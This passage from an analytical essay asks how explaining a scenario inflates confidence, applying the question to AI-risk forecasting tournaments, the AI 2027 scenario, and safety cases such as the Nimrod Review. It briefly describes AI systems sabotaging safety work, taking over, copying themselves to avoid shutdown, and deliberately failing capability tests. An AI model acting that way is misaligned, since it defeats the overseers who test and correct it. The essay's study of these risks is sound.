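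Writing down reasons for one's own forecast is also unlikely to change it. The quiz participants who wrote a reason for an answer they had already chosen became no more confident in it. The forecasters may also have had less contact with the other side than one would expect over four months. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that most other people's notes were hard to read and often seemed hasty. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

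In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

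| Group | Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |

The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log odds, because the sceptics would have had to multiply their odds by more than 300 to reach where the worried group started.

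Even that small change wasn't all due to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and people with extreme estimates often give less extreme ones when asked again, whatever happens in between.

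Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the failure to converge, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Summarising the other side's arguments is fairly close to giving a counterexplanation, which in the laboratory was often enough to bring people back to the control group's estimate. But the baseball fans had held their opinion of the Expos for only a few minutes, whereas the forecasters had often thought about AI before and knew the main arguments on both sides. If explaining has its largest effect on hypotheses that people haven't thought much about, it should have little effect on participants like these.

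The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. The sceptics said they would be more impressed by real demonstrations, such as testers finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, describes the limits of this kind of collaboration.

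The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for specialists. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

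Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no relationship with their estimate of the long-term risks. The answers so far therefore don't show whether the sceptics should have listened more, or which side, if either, was right to hold its position.

### What the designs leave mixed together

Suppose a woman at the Harvard event raised her estimate from 50% to 70%. She may have found it easier to imagine AI killing everyone after following Soares's account of how it could happen, which is the explanation effect. But she may instead have learned something new about how AI companies work, decided that Soares knows more about the subject than she does and moved towards his opinion, or guessed that the people running the survey hoped for a higher number. Her two answers would be the same in each case.

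The difference between newcomers and people who knew the arguments doesn't help to choose between these possibilities, because all of them predict it. Newcomers have more to learn, so new information should move them more. Explaining an Expos victory had less effect on people who knew more about baseball, so the explanation effect should also be stronger in newcomers. And people who know little about a subject have more reason to rely on the speaker.

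A comparison with a control group measures the combined effect of everything that differs between what the groups receive. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so the comparison measures the effect of the headlines as a whole. Field's baseline article accounts for the effects of reading something and answering twice, but the three warnings differ from it in facts, authors and style, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences.

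The music argument in the AI Impacts survey comes closest to measuring people's wish to please, since it had the same introduction as the genuine arguments but no relevant content. People rated it about as compelling as the genuine arguments, which all averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. This suggests that some people were being polite or weren't reading carefully. Politeness may have affected their probability estimates less. In the polls with counterarguments, people often called an argument compelling and then lowered their estimate, which they would be unlikely to do to please someone who had just tried to persuade them.

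Trust in the speaker is easier to isolate. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes research in which an AI system argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. It reports that the conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a human. None of the studies of AI risk kept an argument the same and changed who appeared to be making it.

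Nor did they ask people to come up with their own explanation, as Carroll did and as Hirt and Markman did. The nearest thing is a small informal experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, with 42 members of an online group. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have raised those estimates. People who imagine a threat may also imagine how somebody would respond to it, so a frightening scenario won't necessarily make them expect the worst. But with about 21 people in each group, the result could easily be chance, and nobody estimated the probability of the crisis itself.

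## What the effect could explain in AI catastrophe scenarios and safety cases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known AI catastrophe scenario. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

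The story starts in mid-2025 and goes month by month once it reaches 2027. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, which makes the race closer and makes it harder to slow down. Staff find signs that the company's AI is sabotaging safety work, and a committee votes on whether to carry on. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control.

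Readers therefore get reasons, a chain of events to imagine, and authors who know the subject, which the laboratory experiments mostly studied separately. Eli Lifland, one of those authors, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that a scenario feels more pressing or real to people than an abstract argument. The explanation effect would produce that feeling, but so would a better understanding of the argument.

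### What the second ending can correct

One of Lifland's reasons for writing two endings is that a single ending might have made the authors look more confident than they were. In the baseball experiment, explaining a second plausible winner brought estimates for the Expos back down, so a second ending could in principle lower readers' belief in the first.

A hopeful ending may not do much to lower readers' estimates of catastrophe if they find it hard to believe. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a team with almost no chance, barely reduced estimates of the Expos' chances. Lifland and his co-authors say the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic.

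Both endings also include superhuman AI within a few years, so neither describes how progress might stall. But students who explained two different wins for the same football team ended up with moderate predictions, perhaps because the second task reminded them that the outcome was uncertain. Two endings with a shared premise might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo agrees that a single scenario can create an illusion of certainty, and says he would like a whole tree of scenarios, which would not. His team held a contest for alternatives but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. He has had more success with workshops where people spend three hours writing their own scenarios, then tape them to a wall in order of how fast events move. People who walk along the wall see a range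 of futures that others found believable, which should counter that illusion better than a token alternative.

### Improbable details

Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. The authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether AI would have the wrong goals, but had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. He thinks they gave the AI's specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

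The story would also have been unrealistic if it had used the most likely event at every point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. The best guess for any given month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one strange event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A two-year story without any would therefore probably be too uneventful, so an unlikely detail is not by itself a sign of exaggeration.

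Some of these choices could still mislead readers. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with people's) would kill everyone at less than 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. In the racing ending, it kills nearly everyone. A reader who finishes the story almost certain that a takeover by misaligned AI would mean extinction is more confident than its writers were. Researchers could check for this now by comparing readers' estimates with the authors'.

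### Marcus and the eight longshots

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus argues that narrative technique is "carrying the weight" that forecasting should carry. For example, readers learn about one of the later AI systems through a presidential briefing instead of being told how anyone built it. He also thinks the language moves from fairly neutral to emotional as the story goes on. He compares the effect on readers to the conjunction fallacy, since people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating their probability.

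Marcus then supposes that the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, a result that depends almost entirely on the 5% figure.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 256 |
| 80% | 1 in 6 |

Marcus assumes for simplicity that the steps are independent, but that assumption matters a great deal here. If AI had already taken over most programming, for instance, it would be much more likely to take over AI research too. A step that seems unlikely today may be fairly probable once the earlier steps have happened.

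Kokotajlo agrees that the probability of exactly this scenario is "extremely small", but he expects the real future to have a lot in common with it. Marcus thinks the scenario's timing is probably wrong by years or decades and that AI may never escape human control. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to catastrophe can't settle their disagreement, because a catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

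Marcus's objection is plausible as a claim about readers, but untested. Alexander rewrote the text to be engaging, and Lifland says that scenarios are more compelling to read. But people are also more likely to finish an engaging text, so they may be persuaded by reasons they would have missed in a dull one. Marcus gives no data to distinguish these possibilities.

### Errors in the forecasting model

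The story's graphs and long technical appendices may persuade people in a different way. Few readers have time to check them, and many will reasonably take them as a sign that somebody has done the work. Similarly, people trusted language models more when the models gave longer explanations.

A blogger called titotal did check part of the work, the model that forecasts when AI will outperform human programmers. The model uses *time horizons*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

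4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at an hour or a billionth of a second. The curve might still be a fair approximation for a year or two. But assuming it makes the predicted date very early, so the assumption needs strong support, and titotal thought the support was weak.

jasmi.news summarises titotal's broader complaint as being that the scenario created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors in the model. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response. He disagreed with nearly everything titotal had written about the value of such work in general.

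This criticism is different from Marcus's. A flaw in the model gives readers a reason to rely less on the forecast, even if the prose had no improper influence on them. But correcting the model may not make someone less worried if the vivid story raised their worry and they never opened the appendices. Belief perseverance research suggests that the story could still seem reasonable without the model's support.

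### What has happened since publication

Because the scenario has dates, people can compare it with events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on one programming benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted figure of about $18 billion.

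In August, AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also reported a clear miss. In the scenario, China's government centralizes the country's AI research in mid-2026 and makes it a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median date for AI that matches top human experts was 2028 when the scenario came out, and later became about 2030. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

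The latest change is larger. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months *ahead* of the scenario. In November 2026 they all thought that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance somewhat below 50% but still considered it a serious possibility.

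Marcus, by contrast, expected AI research agents to remain in a "just a demo" phase for years. If METR is right, that forecast now looks wrong. His claim that the writing persuades people beyond what its evidence supports could still be correct, because a reader can be persuaded by good storytelling and still end up with a more accurate forecast.

The track record is also limited evidence for the scenario. The authors did the grading themselves, and some of the early descriptions were already true when they published. More importantly, most of the results so far concern how fast AI improves. They provide little evidence about whether an AI system would acquire the wrong goals and kill people, which is what makes the scenario a catastrophe.

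### Safety cases

Like a catastrophe scenario, a safety case is an explanation, but it concludes that the system is safe. It consists of a *claim* of safety, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft.

Suppose an AI company claims that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. Its evidence is that the model failed forty test attacks. The argument holds only if the tests were no harder than real attacks and the testers got the model's best performance. Evidence for those two assumptions is harder to get, so the company may instead explain why they are probably true. In Brem and Rips's experiments, students who saw only one argument had trouble noticing when it offered an explanation in place of evidence.

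In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases in frontier training, the process that produces the most capable models. A case written before training starts can't include tests of the finished model, so it will depend heavily on tests of earlier models and on an explanation of why the new one should behave similarly.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She worried about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, but would choose different evidence and interpret it differently if asked to show that the system was unsafe. Leveson therefore thinks safety analysis should look for ways a system could fail.

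This is close to Koehler's account of the explanation effect, in which people assume a hypothesis and then search the evidence for support. But Leveson was applying general findings about confirmation bias. She did not have an experiment comparing engineers who wrote safety cases with engineers who didn't.

### The Nimrod Review

Critics most often cite the example of a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

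The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft before the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would probably have exposed the design flaws that caused the fire, some of which were decades old. BAE had left many of the hazards it had listed unresolved. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for about thirty years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

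The review shows that a long, official safety document can reassure people who should be worried, but it is weaker evidence that writing the document raised anyone's confidence. People at BAE and the Ministry of Defence already believed that the aircraft was safe, so writing may have added as little to their confidence as it did for the quiz participants. The main failure was a poor search for hazards. Inquiries investigate accidents, so a single review can't show how often safety cases have led engineers to find and fix a problem.

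A 1978 experiment suggests how readers might miss what a safety case leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches of the diagram, people greatly underestimated how much was missing. A safety case that deals carefully with thirty hazards could likewise make it harder to think of one it omits.

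### Replies from defenders

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that the people responsible for the equipment could understand and use. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on safety arguments for computer systems, made a more detailed proposal in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want writers to look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons an argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. In the cyberattack example, a defeater might be that the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. The company would have to look for evidence of that or admit it can't rule it out.

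Looking for defeaters is a form of counterexplanation, and the laboratory results on counterexplanation are generally encouraging. But some quiz participants defended their answer when asked for a reason against it, which suggests how the search for defeaters could go wrong. A company that picks its own defeaters might also choose weak ones, which would do as little good as imagining a Marlins victory. It would be safer for someone else to choose them, ideally someone who gains from finding a real problem.

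Defenders of safety cases can also reply that people will judge whether a system is safe with or without one, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to criticize. That is a good reason to require a safety case, but it doesn't show that the writers' confidence is justified.

### Authors are closer to the experiments than readers

People who write catastrophe scenarios and safety cases produce explanations, as participants in most of the classic experiments did. If the laboratory results apply to anyone in this debate, they should apply more directly to the writers than to the readers.

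The *AI 2027* team spent far longer on the task than any participant. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work, while the baseball fans explained an Expos victory in a single session. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it all away and did it again.

Kokotajlo recommends writing scenarios because authors learn from doing it. During one war game, players suggested that advanced AI might design reliable lie detectors for people. His team then realised that governments could use these detectors to check whether the other side was keeping a treaty, which would make agreements between the United States and China easier to reach. He had not thought of this before. *AI 2027* also says that working through the whole picture can make a possibility seem "more or less likely". Such discoveries can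 justify a change of mind if the authors would also have noticed any that pointed the other way.

The effect may be smaller on these authors than on students. They chose their hypothesis because they already took it seriously, and they knew a great deal about it. Such knowledge seemed to weaken the effect among the baseball fans. Kokotajlo's median date was roughly the one in the story when the project began, but it had moved later by the time of publication. Months of describing an AI takeoff in 2027 evidently did not keep his forecast at that year. But nobody knows what he would have believed if he had spent the time on something else.

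The authors recognise part of the problem. In a note to the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they say they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views when they chose numbers for their model. The update added two new methods of forecasting automated programming to the original one. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave about the same date, and became a little more confident. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be, because he guessed the main inputs to all three himself.

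Employers often give the engineers who write safety cases a conclusion to explain, just as researchers gave one to the baseball fans. The engineers may also want the product to succeed. However, people who write catastrophe scenarios or safety cases usually know that critics will examine their work, and a similar expectation reduced bias in Schuette and Fazio's experiment.

If months of writing make an author too confident, readers who trust the author may adopt some of that confidence, even if reading the text does not directly make them overconfident. This would apply equally to an expert who predicts disaster and one who vouches for a product.

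### How to estimate the effect's share

An experiment with three randomly assigned groups could put an upper limit on how much of a scenario's influence comes from the explanation effect. The control group only estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. The second group first explains, without help, how a catastrophe could happen, and the third first reads a scenario. The numbers below are invented.

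| Group | Typical estimate | Log odds | Rise above control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | −2.20 | n/a |
| Explained a catastrophe unaided | 15% | −1.73 | 0.46 |
| Read a scenario | 20% | −1.39 | 0.81 |

Explaining alone produces 0.46 of the 0.81, or 57%. The other 43% would have to come from what the scenario adds, such as new facts, better reasons and trust in its authors. Measured in percentage points, explaining's share would be 5 out of 10, or 50%.

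The 57% is an upper limit only if reading a scenario produces no stronger an explanation effect than writing an explanation does. Reading could produce a stronger one, because a skilled author can make a catastrophe easier to imagine than most people could by themselves, and someone who struggles to explain one may even become less worried. The calculation also assumes that the effects add on the log-odds scale, so that new facts count for the same amount however vivid the story is.

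Critics of scenarios usually want to go further and call the 57% unwarranted. That would be true only if none of the rise in the second group was justified. But people who think about how AI could cause a catastrophe may remember a real danger, and should then raise their estimates somewhat. If half of that group's unaided rise was justified, the unwarranted share is at most 28%, or 14% if reading also induces only half as much of the effect as writing.

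### Why existing results can't fill in the table

None of the studies of AI risk asked people to write their own explanation of a catastrophe, so the middle row is missing. The size of the effect in another setting can't stand in for it. Explaining an Expos victory raised its log odds by about 0.96, and reading news about AI and extinction raised the log odds in Georgiadis's surveys by about 0.49. Dividing the first number by the second would imply that the explanation effect accounts for 196% of the influence of the news, which is absurd.

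Many laboratory results are not probabilities. In Hirt and Markman's experiment, students rated the link between risk-taking and success on a 13-point scale, and two of the groups differed by 2.0 points. The students were not rating the chance of an event, so nothing in the experiment supports converting this difference into a change in probability. Treating the scale's twelve steps as the range from 0% to 100% would make the difference about 17 percentage points. That would move someone from 50% to 67%, which doubles the odds, or from 5% to 22%, which multiplies them by more than five.

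Extinction is also hard to ask about. Estimates for the Expos started near 50%, but many people put extinction at a few percent or less, and researchers have hardly studied the effect at such low probabilities. An answer of 0% can't be converted to log odds. The answer format had an enormous effect on the public's estimates of extinction risk, and it could easily outweigh everything in the table.

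Even a well-designed experiment would have to be large. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, which is plausible if some people say 1% and others say 50%. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% estimate would run from about 15% to nearly 100%. With 3,200 in each group, it would still run from about 47% to 68%.

### The same test for claims that AI is safe

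Researchers could use the same design for safety cases. Suppose a control group thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will cause serious harm within a year. A second group explains, without help, why the system will be safe, and gives an estimate of 7%. A third group reads the developer's safety case and gives an estimate of 5%. In log odds, explaining alone lowers the estimate by 0.39 and reading the case lowers it by 0.75. On the same assumptions as before, explaining would account for at most 52% of the reduction from reading the case.

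A change in belief is the same size in log odds whether the question is about harm or safety, because the log odds of one are minus the log odds of the other. A rise in confidence in safety from 90% to 95% more than halves the odds of harm, though it looks small. In log odds, it is nearly as large as the scenario's rise from 10% to 20%. People who complain that a frightening story has doubled someone's estimate of catastrophe should be about as suspicious of a reassuring document that halves it.

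The second assumption needs the same care here. An engineer who tries to explain why a system is safe may remember a safeguard that works, and should then worry less. A reader of a safety case may learn about tests that nobody outside the company knew of, which would justify a much larger change in belief than anything the reader could have thought of alone.

The most important readers of a safety case are the regulators and executives who decide whether to allow a system, and there are too few of them for an experiment with thousands of people. Researchers would have to use substitutes, such as engineers from other industries, who might react differently from an executive whose company loses money each month it delays a release.
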